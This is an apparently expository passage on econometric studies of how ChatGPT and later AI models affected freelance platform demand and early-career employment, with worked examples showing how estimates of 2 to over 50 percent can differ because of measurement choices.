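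$$Y_{it} = \beta\,(\text{Post}_t \times T_i) + \gamma X_{it} + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for freelancer $i$ in month $t$, $T_i$ is 1 for the treated group, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 after November 2022. The constants $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_t$ do the same work as in an event study. $X_{it}$ holds the freelancer's feedback score, past income and number of past jobs. These controls are a slight risk, since ChatGPT may itself have changed a writer's recent income, but leaving them out gives estimates of about the same size with more noise.

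Hui and colleagues report that monthly jobs fell by 2 percent ($\beta$ = −0.020, standard error 0.004) and monthly earnings by 5.2 percent ($\beta$ = −0.052, standard error 0.016). In the event study, the two groups move together before the release, and the gap then widens month by month. The result holds when they match writers to other freelancers with similar past employment, income, education and ratings. It also holds when they compare writers with their own outcomes in the same calendar months a year earlier, which rules out an ordinary seasonal dip.

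They then repeated the exercise for two image generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, with designers and artists as the treated group. Jobs fell by 2.1 percent and earnings by 5.2 percent. These results closely match those for writers, which is reassuring because the date and the workers are different, so an unrelated event that hurt writers in late 2022 would not explain both. But the second test is weaker because the data start in January 2022 and the "after" period starts after April 2022, which leaves only about four months to check that the groups were moving in parallel. Midjourney also came out only in July, so the "after" period includes time before its release.

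### Percentages when most months are empty

The figure of 2 percent is misleading, for a reason that affects much of this literature. As in Qiao and colleagues' data, most freelancers start no job in most months, and a plain logarithm can't handle the zeros. Hui and colleagues use the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

$$\operatorname{asinh}(y) = \ln\left(y + \sqrt{y^2 + 1}\right)$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh($y$), equals 0 when $y$ is 0 and behaves like a logarithm when $y$ is large. A change of −0.02 therefore means a fall of about 2 percent when values are large, but it can't be read as a percentage when values are mostly 0 or 1. Suppose that 10 of 100 writers start one job each in a month, and after the release only 9 do, a fall of 10 percent. Since asinh(1) is 0.88, the average outcome falls from 0.088 to 0.079, and the regression estimate is −0.009, which looks like a fall of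 0.9 percent.

Hui and colleagues also estimate that the chance of a writer starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 10 percent of its earlier level. Writers who did find work started about 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these declines imply about 14 percent fewer jobs. An earlier version of the paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), gives the share of months with work as 18 percent, which would make the fall in jobs about 11 percent. Both totals are rough because the writers who find work after the release are not quite the same people as before, but both are several times larger than the headline estimate.

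The estimated effect on earnings also depends on the currency unit. If the study had recorded income in cents, every positive income would have risen by about 4.6 (ln 100) on the transformed scale, and every zero would have stayed at zero. With 1.2 percentage points fewer people earning anything, the coefficient would have moved from −0.052 to about −0.107, although nobody's income had changed. The estimate is therefore good evidence that earnings fell, but poor evidence of how much they fell. Poisson regression avoids this problem because it can handle zeros and its coefficients are proportional changes. Hui and colleagues report that their results generally hold in such models, and anyone repeating the study would do well to report those estimates first.

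### Did a good record protect anyone?

Upwork awards a "Top Rated" badge to freelancers with strong records. In the 2023 version, the coefficient is −0.017 for writers without the badge and −0.041 for writers with it. Estimates based on other signs of quality, such as high past earnings or a high hourly rate, mostly show the same pattern, though many are not statistically significant. Hui and colleagues conclude that being a high-quality freelancer offered no protection and suggest that the best freelancers may have lost the most.

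The published size of this effect can't be right as worded. The 2024 paper describes an extra 0.5 percent fall in jobs for each 1 percent increase in past earnings, and its publisher, INFORMS, repeats this in the press release *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*. Taken literally, this means a writer who had earned 10 percent more than a colleague would have an extra 5 percent fall in jobs, but the average coefficient is only 2 percent. If past earnings enter the regression as a logarithm, which seems likely, the extra 0.5 percent fall corresponds to nearly tripling past earnings.

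Months without work also complicate the comparison between top-rated writers and newcomers. Suppose a top-rated writer finds work in 40 percent of months and a newcomer in 10 percent, and each loses a tenth of those months. The top-rated writer's rate drops by 4 percentage points and the newcomer's by 1, so the regression shows a loss about four times as large for the top-rated writer, even though both lost the same share of their work. The larger coefficient therefore doesn't show that top-rated writers lost proportionally more, and they could even have lost a smaller share.

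### Counting what clients ask for

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) counts job posts, which record what clients want to buy, because a freelancer's contracts can fall when she raises her rates or takes a holiday. The dataset contains 1.39 million posts from a large, unnamed platform, covering July 2021 to July 2023. Clients tag each post with the skills it needs, and an algorithm clustered the posts according to which tags tend to appear together.

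*Who Is AI Replacing? The Impact of Generative AI on Online Freelancing Platforms* compares three "automation-prone" clusters of job posts with three "manual-intensive" ones, counting the posts in each cluster by week and country. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts in the automation-prone clusters had fallen by 21 percent relative to the manual ones. The relative fall was 30 percent for writing, 21 percent for software, app and web development, and 10 percent for engineering. Posts fell more in clusters that people more often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", by about an additional 8 percent for each standard deviation of search interest.

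The control group, oddly named "manual", consists of data entry, audio services and video services, and this choice affects the estimate. Demirci and colleagues publish the average log number of posts in each cluster before and after the release. It fell by 0.24 in data entry but by only 0.07 in both audio and video, an average of 0.13 across the three. Writing fell by 0.49, so the difference is −0.36, which corresponds to the published 30 percent decline. The same averages can be used to calculate the estimate for other control groups.

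| Treated work | Published estimate | Data entry as the only control | Audio and video as the only controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | −30% | −22% | −34% |
| Software, app and web | −21% | −11% | −25% |
| Engineering | −10% | 0% | −16% |

If ChatGPT had already taken over some data entry, then data entry is a contaminated control and the right-hand column is closer to the truth. If 2023 was a bad year for all low-paid online desk work while demand for video was growing for unrelated reasons, the middle column is better, and engineering lost nothing. We can't tell from the posts alone which is right. The finding that writing lost at least a fifth is robust because it holds in both columns.

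Other estimation methods give a somewhat smaller overall fall. One of them, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the control clusters so that their past tracks the treated clusters as closely as possible, and gives a fall of 16 percent. For engineering, a model designed for counts doubles the estimated fall to about 21 percent. The empty-months problem affects this estimate too, since about half of the engineering cells had no posts in a given week.

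For image generators, Demirci and colleagues use 20 July 2022 as the start date, three months later than Hui and colleagues do, and find 17 percent fewer posts over the following year for graphic design and 3D modelling together. Stopping the data before ChatGPT's release reduces the estimate to 13 percent. The graphic design result holds under every method they tried, but with one method the estimated fall for 3D modelling is under 3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

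### More bidders for each job

When clients post fewer jobs, the loss to freelancers depends on how many freelancers keep bidding. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023, and the bids on them. It grouped jobs with similar skill requirements into 1,083 submarkets and compared the submarkets closer to what language models can do against the rest. Posts fell by 0.221 on the log scale, or about 20 percent, and bids by 0.168, or about 15 percent. Bids per job therefore rose, by 0.138, so freelancers who stayed had a lower chance of winning each bid. The total value of the contracts also fell, but the size of that fall is uncertain because the paper's text gives 34.6 percent and its table gives 0.315 on the log scale, or about 27 percent.

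Bids fell least in programming. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 freelancers who were active both before and after the release and found that they shifted their bids towards programming jobs, especially if they came from the most exposed submarkets. Highly rated freelancers shifted most. The researchers attribute the shift to ChatGPT helping people write code that they could not have written alone. A displaced copywriter may therefore start competing with web developers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a study by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers bid on fewer jobs and some left the platform.

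A rise in bids per job could also mean that more people were looking for work, for instance after layoffs elsewhere. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) tested this with job posts from another platform in *Winners and losers of generative AI*. In the work that ChatGPT could most easily replace, applicants per post rose by 0.20 on the log scale while posts fell by 0.28. Total applications therefore changed by about −0.08, with a standard error of about 0.10, so there was no sign of a large increase in applicants. The budgets that employers stated did not change significantly either. The simplest interpretation is that about the same number of people were competing for fewer jobs.

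### Losses in narrow kinds of work

Teutloff and colleagues sorted more than three million job posts from between January 2021 and September 2023 into 116 skill clusters, then labelled each cluster using human judgement and the language model GPT-4o. Twelve clusters are "substitutable", meaning that a non-expert with a language model could do the job about as well as a freelancer. In 59 "complementary" clusters, the model could at least halve the time an expert needs, but a non-expert could not use it to do the job alone. The other 45, where the model gives only limited help, are the control group.

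Posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 24 percent relative to the control group, while the complementary clusters as a whole showed no significant change. Most of the 24 percent gap came from growth in the control clusters, where posts rose by 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and conclude that substitutable posts themselves fell by 7 percent. But relative changes multiply, so the subtraction has to be done on the log scale. This gives 0.16 − 0.28 = −0.12, or about 11 percent fewer posts than before the release.

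The loss is 24 percent or 11 percent, depending on the counterfactual. The 24 percent figure is right if writing would have grown with the rest of the platform, but the growth in the control group needs an explanation before anyone relies on that assumption. Teutloff and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, the shortage of workers in the United States around that time, which may have led employers to hire freelancers. They see no reason why the shortage would have favoured some clusters over others.

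Within the substitutable group, losses varied widely by type of work. Posts for "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent and for property descriptions by 52 percent, compared with 20 percent for blog writing and 23 percent for translation between Western European languages. Fiction writing and script writing showed no significant fall. The losses were concentrated in jobs of three weeks or less, and the smaller falls in longer jobs were not statistically significant. In the complementary group, posts for AI chatbot development rose by 179 percent. Posts that asked for inexperienced freelancers fell significantly in the complementary clusters, even though the group as a whole showed no change.

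The most extreme of these numbers are the least reliable. The study estimates the effect separately for each of 71 clusters, and some clusters were already drifting before the release. The estimates are noisy, so the highest and lowest are partly due to luck. A second study would probably find a fall of less than 59 percent for "About Us" pages, though still a large one.

### How 2, 21 and over 50 percent can all be right

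The published figures for ChatGPT's first year differ by a factor of more than 20, and nobody need have made a mistake.

| Study | What it counts | Treated work | Control group | Data end | Published fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | New jobs per freelancer | Writing and editing | Less affected services | April 2023 | 2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Writing, software, engineering | Data entry, audio, video | July 2023 | 21% |
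| Liu and colleagues | Job posts | 917 of 1,083 submarkets | Less exposed submarkets | August 2023 | 22% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts | 12 substitutable clusters | 45 unaffected clusters | September 2023 | 24% overall, up to 59% in one cluster |

The largest source of disagreement is what each study counts. In Demirci and colleagues' data, clients awarded as few as 25 percent of posts, so the number of posts can fall a lot without any loss of contracts. Suppose 100 posts lead to 25 hires. If clients withdraw 20 posts and only 2 of those would have led to a hire, posts fall by 20 percent and contracts by 8 percent.

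Hui and colleagues' data also include only freelancers whose accounts were still open in April 2023. If 100 writers have one contract each, and then contracts fall to 80 and 15 writers close their accounts, the 85 who remain share 80 contracts. The average remaining writer has lost 6 percent, while the market has lost 20 percent. Freelancers who replace lost writing jobs with other work make the measured loss smaller still, because the study counts all their jobs, while a count of writing posts would leave out the other work.

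The transformed scale then makes the remaining effect look smaller. Based on the figures above, the 2 percent fall corresponds to a drop of between 11 and 14 percent in jobs, which is much closer to the other studies' estimates.

The breadth of the treated category explains most of the remaining spread. The 21 percent estimate averages writing at 30 percent with engineering at 10 percent, and the 24 percent estimate averages "About Us" pages with fiction. A researcher who narrows the definition of treated work after seeing the results can produce a much larger figure. The length of the follow-up also matters, because the gap Hui and colleagues measured was still widening when their data ended, five months after the release. Teutloff and colleagues have about ten months of data.

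No published estimate exactly measures how much paid freelance writing disappeared in ChatGPT's first year. Job posts for writing fell by 20 to 30 percent relative to other work, and the contracts of writers who stayed on the platforms fell by perhaps half as much.

### Three years after ChatGPT

The first studies could not show whether the losses would fade as clients and freelancers adjusted. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses Upwork profiles from March 2026 to follow 49,610 workers and 2.26 million contracts over 21 quarters, starting in early 2021. Each worker has an exposure score from 0 to 1, based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings for a language model alone. Photography scores close to 0, and legal translation scores highest.

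After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed categories fell by 7.0 percent relative to unexposed ones. In the last four quarters, which end in March 2026, the gap was 9.6 percent. A worker of average exposure is about a third of the way up the exposure scale, which implies a loss of a little over 2 percent for that worker over the whole period. These percentages again understate the decline, because the outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, and 52 percent of worker-quarters have no contracts. If the losses were spread evenly across workers, the 7.0 percent estimate would correspond to a fall of at least 15 percent in contracts.

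The growth over time is the more important finding, but the sample makes it hard to interpret. Siddiq and Zhang include only workers who had a contract in 2022 and whose profile was still visible in 2026. The second condition leaves out anyone who gave up and closed an account, which hides part of the loss. The first condition produces a decline of its own, because people come and go on these platforms, and a group chosen for being active in one year will be less active in later years whatever happens. If translators always turned over faster than photographers, their contracts would have fallen faster anyway. The event study can't rule this out, because the selection affects the years before 2022 differently from the years after it.

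Siddiq and Zhang also offer the best evidence so far on what happened to skilled freelancers. They built a model that predicts a worker's contracts from their profile, and measured how much each part of the profile contributes to the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of workers' self-descriptions, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 percent after the release, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 percent. The contributions add up to predicted demand, so some decline was inevitable when demand fell, but the hourly rate's contribution didn't have to rise. Clients also moved towards cheaper workers, and the advantage of workers with strong profiles shrank. This fits the idea that a client who can use ChatGPT sees less reason to pay extra for an excellent writer, though it doesn't prove that clients reason this way.

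### Following clients' spending

Job posts and contracts show that clients bought less freelance work, but not that the same clients bought AI instead. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) tracks both kinds of spending by the same firms from 2021 to 2025, using records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments. Freelance marketplaces' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that paid freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later.

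To estimate substitution, Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT, then compared how each group's spending changed. The firms that had relied most on freelancers cut that spending most and, relative to the least reliant firms, increased their AI spending most. Dividing the AI increase by the freelance cut gives 3 cents more spent on AI providers for each dollar less spent on freelancers among the most reliant firms, and 30 cents in the next group.

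This is the most direct test of substitution in the freelance literature, but it has a serious flaw. The sample includes only firms that bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022, and the firms are grouped by how much they bought. A firm that spent unusually heavily on freelancers that spring, say to rebuild its website, would spend less later with or without ChatGPT. Such firms fall disproportionately into the top group, so that group's spending would drop even if AI had no effect. The top group was already spending significantly more at the end of 2021 than in the baseline quarters, which hints at this problem. Comparing the groups does not remove the bias, because it differs between them.

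The estimated exchange rate, 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar of lost freelance spending, has these problems and others. If part of the fall in freelance spending was ordinary decline, the true figure is more than 3 cents for each dollar that AI replaced. If some of the AI spending went on products that no freelancer would have made, it is less. The estimate also leaves out payments to Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the wages of any engineers hired to make the AI work. The data still support the more modest finding that the firms which used to buy the most freelance work became the heaviest buyers of AI, as one would expect if AI was replacing freelancers.

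Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, study substitution by comparing what people do with ChatGPT to what they post on Upwork. The researchers work at OpenAI and Upwork, so they could use both companies' records. For each of 63 kinds of work, they divided its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. They then checked whether each kind had gained or lost share on Upwork by late 2025.

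The pattern fits substitution in 43 of the 63 kinds of work, which were either relatively common on ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or relatively rare on ChatGPT and gained share. Content writing is the clearest case, with posts falling more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Of the 20 kinds that do not fit, 14 lost share on Upwork even though people seldom used ChatGPT for them. Chin and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. It could understate substitution, because a category with an unusually low share of posts in early 2023 would look intensive in AI and then tend to recover. A more serious limit is that the baseline comes after ChatGPT's release, so it already includes the early losses that the other studies measured.

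Their report also shows that posts involving AI, such as adding a chatbot to an application, have fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month. When such a post leads to an hourly contract, the freelancer works about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, at nearly the same posted hourly rate. A study that counts only posts would give an AI post the same weight as a post for an "About Us" page and miss the difference in paid hours.

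### What platform records leave out

Work that disappears from a platform may still be done elsewhere. Clients can hire a freelancer they already know directly, or give the work to an employee. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that the shift to employees explains why posts for beginners fell in complementary work, since a junior employee with ChatGPT can now do what the firm used to send out. In that case the freelancer has lost the job, but a person is still paid to do the work. Hui and colleagues cite research by John Horton suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms and that online and offline hiring rarely replace each other, but that research dates from 2017, five years before the change being studied.

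AI has also changed the platforms themselves, because freelancers can use it to write bids and clients can use it to write job posts, both with less effort than before. Siddiq and Zhang cite experiments in which an AI tool made cover letters better tailored to the job, but tailoring became a weaker predictor of who got a reply. They also cite experiments in which AI drafting made job posts more generic. A rise in bids per job may therefore no longer mean that more people want the work. A rise in posts may not mean more hiring either, since an employer with an AI drafting tool might post more readily and with less intention to hire. Total applications weren't rising in 2023, so the early evidence on competition is probably sound. For 2026, a researcher would want to count contracts and payments as well.

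Platform owners also change how their sites work. Three of these studies sort job posts by skill tags, which a platform can rename or retire. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, the tag "news writing style" disappears in 2023, while "news writing", which began in 2022, continues. Without correction, demand for one kind of work would seem to collapse while demand for nearly identical work boomed. They merged 286 clusters into 116 largely to prevent this. A change in fees, or in which freelancers the search page shows first, is harder to correct for because outsiders rarely know about it. If a platform responded to ChatGPT by promoting some categories over others, a difference-in-differences estimate would include the effect of the promotion.

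Finally, very few people work this way. By one estimate that Demirci and colleagues cite, 8.5 million freelancers worldwide had found work through online platforms by 2020, and 2.3 million of them did it full time, in a global workforce of more than three billion. Even among Ramp's customers that bought from freelance marketplaces, these purchases never exceeded about two-thirds of one percent of spending. The work is also unusual, since clients have already divided it into tasks small enough to hand to a stranger, and a chatbot can often do a task that a stranger can finish from a written brief. Hui and colleagues therefore warn against applying their percentages to ordinary employment. An employer who needs fewer product descriptions may give the copywriter other work, or may wait until she leaves and not replace her, and Upwork data would show neither change.

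## Estimating the effect with payroll and vacancy data

Employers adjust more slowly than freelancers' clients do, often by not replacing people who leave. The effect of a release on ordinary employment should therefore appear first in job advertisements, then in hiring, and only slowly in headcount.

Suppose firms employ 100 junior copywriters, 30 percent of whom leave each year, and normally hire 30 replacements a year. If a release immediately cuts hiring to 24 a year, headcount falls to 94 after one year, 90 after two and 87 after three. The gap in employment widens for years after a single drop in hiring, even though the firms dismiss nobody.

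### What each dataset records

To detect displacement, a researcher needs frequent data on workers' ages and occupations, from a sample large enough to split into narrow groups. No public U.S. source has all of this.

| Data | Frequency | What it records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Employment Statistics (survey of employers) | Monthly | Jobs by industry | Occupations |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (survey of employers) | Yearly, from three years of answers | Jobs by occupation and area | Recent changes |
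| Current Population Survey (survey of households) | Monthly | Age, occupation, industry | Too few people in narrow groups |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (government administrative records) | Quarterly | Jobs, hires, exits and earnings by age, industry and state | Occupations |
| ADP (a payroll company's records) | Monthly | Age, job title, base pay | Firms that use other providers |
| Lightcast (online job advertisements) | Monthly | Job title, skills, years of experience required | Whether anyone got the job |

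Industry data are a poor substitute for occupation data, because a hospital's programmers and nurses both count as hospital jobs. Contracting out can also move work between industries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) notes that American manufacturers moved so many production workers to staffing agencies in the 1990s that whether manufacturing's production jobs rose or fell depended on how those workers were counted.

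The household survey provides the official unemployment rate, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). It records occupations and includes the self-employed, whom employers' reports leave out. Government wage records cover far more people, and the Census Bureau links them to employers by Social Security number, according to the same report. But employers' tax filings rarely state a worker's occupation.

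Asking employers directly whether AI changed their staffing doesn't fill these gaps. The Congressional Research Service gives a precedent from the early 2000s, when the government asked firms the reason for each mass layoff. From 2004 to 2011, firms attributed about 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad, while later research associated Chinese imports with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The two figures don't cover quite the same thing, but much of the difference is understandable, because a firm that loses customers to a rival may know only that sales are down, not that the rival imports its goods or uses a new technology.

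### Young workers in ADP's payrolls

In the most influential payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (revised August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million American workers. They kept only the firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five exposure groups, or quintiles, using the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. They then counted the employees in each age and exposure group every month and divided by that group's count for November 2022.

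Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 percent up to June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. For workers aged 22 to 25 the picture is different. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, the index would stand at 1.10 instead of 0.89, and

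$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

The shortfall is therefore 19 percent, which is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The two most exposed quintiles held about 57 percent of this age group's jobs in November 2022, so the group's total employment changed by 0.57 × (−11) + 0.43 × 10, or about −2 percent. The group also accounts for only 7.4 percent of employment in the sample (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

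The 19 percent shortfall depends on the assumption that young people's exposed jobs would have grown by 10 percent too. Employment in the two most exposed quintiles also grew by about 10 percent among workers aged 35 to 49, which gives the assumption some support. Using those workers as the control group would give nearly the same shortfall. The gap shrinks quickly with age in a regression that compares the most exposed quintile with the least exposed, on a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018.

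| Age | Change in employment, most exposed quintile relative to least (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | 2.9 |

Only the first estimate is statistically significant. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the gap for those aged 26 to 30 is −7.4 points and significant, so any effect may not stop sharply at age 25.

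The gap comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were absent the month before, and an exit when the reverse happens. Since 2022 exit rates have fallen, and among young workers they have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates, however, have diverged. This resembles the invented copywriter example, but a general hiring slowdown could produce some of the same pattern. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse worker may have started at 18. A hiring freeze that hit every occupation equally would then reduce this age group's employment more in exposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree.

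Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Claude in them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percent more for each standard deviation increase in use where Claude completes the task. Use where Claude assists a person had no significant relation to these workers' employment. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, though the comparison relies on conversation logs from a single company. The researchers call their findings descriptive facts and caution that they do not estimate a causal effect of AI.

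### Why earlier versions reported 13 and 16 percent

Earlier versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reported a relative decline of 13 percent, with data to July 2025, and then 16 percent, with data to September 2025. Those figures came from a regression that compares exposure groups inside the same firm. In simplified form it is

$$\log E[y_{fqt}] = \alpha_{fq} + \beta_{ft} + \gamma_{qt}$$

where $y_{fqt}$ is the number of employees of a given age in firm $f$, exposure quintile $q$ and month $t$. The term $\alpha_{fq}$ accounts for lasting differences in size between groups. The firm-by-month effect $\beta_{ft}$ absorbs anything that raises or lowers all of a firm's groups in the same proportion in that month. What remains, $\gamma_{qt}$, is the change in each quintile relative to the least exposed one.

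Suppose an advertising agency employs 100 young writers and 10 young cleaners, and a hotel employs 100 young cleaners. The agency loses clients and cuts both groups by a fifth, while the hotel cuts no one. In the raw counts, employment falls by 20 percent for writers and about 2 percent for cleaners. The regression shows no gap, because the agency cut both groups equally. That result is right if the clients left because of a recession, but if they left because ChatGPT writes their copy, the regression has removed the displacement from the estimate.

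Brynjolfsson and colleagues now put the simple ratio first because it needs no such modelling. By that measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened to 19 percent. The other 2 points of the rise from the published 13 percent come from the change of method. The estimates inside firms have become less stable. The August 2025 version gave a coefficient of −0.117 for the most exposed quintile, a fall of about 11 percent, slightly less than the published 13. The researchers later matched job titles to occupations more accurately and filled in missing titles. With the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate for June 2026 is −0.053 and no longer significant, though the next quintile still shows a significant fall of about 12 percent. A looser rule that admits more firms gives significant falls of roughly 7 and 11 percent for the two quintiles. Young people's exposed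 jobs have therefore declined inside firms too, but by clearly less than 19 percent.

### Whether ADP's clients are typical

The ADP sample has few firms with under ten employees and a large share of manufacturers. Keeping only firms that survived the whole period also selects for successful ones. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3 percent, while national employment grew by 3.1 percent. A young person who takes a job at a new start-up instead of an established company would not appear in the sample.

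Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the ADP sample against the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles of young workers was −13.2 points in ADP but only −2.2 in the survey, which was not significantly different from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional services, information and finance, at −23 and −21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the gap was −7 points in ADP and +25 in the survey. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey, but the survey's unweighted gap is still only −4.7. The evidence for a decline is good in white-collar industries, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

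About 30 percent of the payroll records have no job title. The researchers fill the gaps from the same worker's other months, which lowers the June 2026 index for the most exposed young workers from 0.92 to 0.88. One likely reason is that they can fill a gap in 2022 from any later month, but can fill a gap in June 2026 only from earlier months. Since this would lower the count in every exposure group, it should affect the 11 percent fall more than the 19 percent ratio.

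### Early-career hiring in government records

Government records don't depend on which firms are ADP clients. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators to follow workers aged 22 to 24. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker ranks state-industry pairs, such as insurance in Ohio, by AI exposure and compares them. Each pair includes both exposed and unexposed jobs, so the estimated effect is probably smaller than it would be in a comparison of occupations.

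In the most exposed fifth of cells, early-career employment fell by a regression-adjusted 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. The ADP shortfall was 15 percent in mid-2025, at the end of those ten quarters. The two studies use different workers, age bands and definitions of exposure, so their agreement is better evidence for the decline than either number alone.

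Tucker also finds that the number of hires fell immediately after the release and that this drop explains most of the lost employment. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk. If employment falls from 100 to 88 workers and quarterly hires fall from 20 to 17.6, the hiring rate is still 20 percent, although firms are hiring 12 percent fewer people. A researcher who looks only at the rate could mistake this for a recovery.

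### A counterfactual built from industry growth

Crane and Soto ask about coders of all ages, and their benchmark, in which coders keep a constant share of each industry's jobs, takes several steps to build. Suppose there are 100 coders, 60 in software companies and 40 in banks. Over a year, the number of other workers grows by 5 percent in software and 10 percent in banking. If coders had kept pace in each industry, their number would have grown by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percent, to 107. If there are actually 103, something specific to coders accounts for the missing 4. Crane and Soto do this every month, with

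$$z_t = \sum_i s_{i,t-1}\, g_{i,t}$$

where $s_{i,t-1}$ is the share of all coders who worked in industry $i$ the month before, and $g_{i,t}$ is the growth of that industry's employment excluding coders. Compounding the monthly $z_t$ gives the counterfactual series $Z_t$.

Excluding coders from the industry growth benchmark matters because they make up about 45 percent of the workforce in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most of them. If the number of coders there fell by 10 percent and other staffing stayed constant, total industry employment would fall by 4.5 percent. A benchmark that included coders would therefore attribute almost half of the decline in coders to an industry slump.

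The last step is a regression on the gap between actual coder employment $e_t$ and the benchmark:

$$\ln e_t - \ln Z_t = \alpha + \beta_1 \text{Post}_t + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 (\text{Post}_t \times t) + \varepsilon_t$$

$\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from November 2022, $\beta_2$ is the trend in the gap before then, and $\beta_3$ is the change in that trend afterwards. Coders were already falling behind their industries by about 1 percent a year. After November 2022 the yearly loss grew by 3.2 points (standard error 0.6), which Crane and Soto report as about 3 percent. The estimate is similar in industries with many coders (3.6) and few coders (3.0). For the least exposed occupations, used as a check, the change is +0.3 and not significant.

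The method assumes that an industry's good and bad years change employment in all its occupations proportionally. If software firms had overhired coders in particular during the pandemic and then corrected for it, the benchmark would not capture this. The result also depends on which workers are counted as coders. When Crane and Soto make the group a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates remain negative, but about half lose statistical significance, probably in part because the household survey's sample is small. Total employment also grew more slowly in the household survey than in the employer survey after the pandemic, so they take only the shares of workers from the household survey and scale them to the employer survey's totals. This correction changes the published job counts but not the gap.

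### Junior and senior software vacancies

Job advertisements should change before headcount does. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compares American advertisements for software developers that ask for three years of experience or less with those that ask for four or more. The data come from Lightcast, which collects postings from more than 50,000 online sources. The main sample contains about 575,000 postings from the 12 months before ChatGPT's release and the 12 months starting with it, grouped by job title, metropolitan area and month.

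Junior vacancies fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. In the event study, the estimates are near zero before November 2022, then turn negative and stay negative. Mechanical engineers, whose work is less exposed to AI, show no such break.

The comparison with other computing occupations is less favourable. Junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones by 11 to 13 percent more for software developers than for those occupations, but the same regression shows a relative fall of about 14 percent in those occupations too. Together, its coefficients imply a fall of about 25 percent for software, well above the main estimate. The finding that junior vacancies fell further in software is therefore more credible than the estimate of how much further.

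These numbers also capture changes in the experience employers ask for, not just lost jobs. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, the average experience required in software job advertisements rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years, and nearly all of the increase came from employers asking for more under the same job titles. Suppose there are 100 junior and 100 senior vacancies, and employers rewrite 7 of the junior ones to ask for four years instead of three. The counts become 93 and 107, a 13 percent fall in junior vacancies relative to senior ones, although firms want as many developers as before. Those 7 jobs are no longer open to new graduates, but a measure of total displacement should not count them as lost.

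Westby and colleagues acknowledge that vacancies show what employers request, not whom they hire. Their main analysis excludes postings that state no experience requirement, though they report similar results when they predict the missing values.

### One release or a dividing line

The ADP study uses November 2022 as a dividing line and sets every index to 1 in that month, so the lines for exposed and less exposed work meet there whatever happened. The later gap between them includes the effect of every model up to June 2026. It widened steadily for more than three years, which fits spreading adoption and improving models better than the effect of one chatbot.

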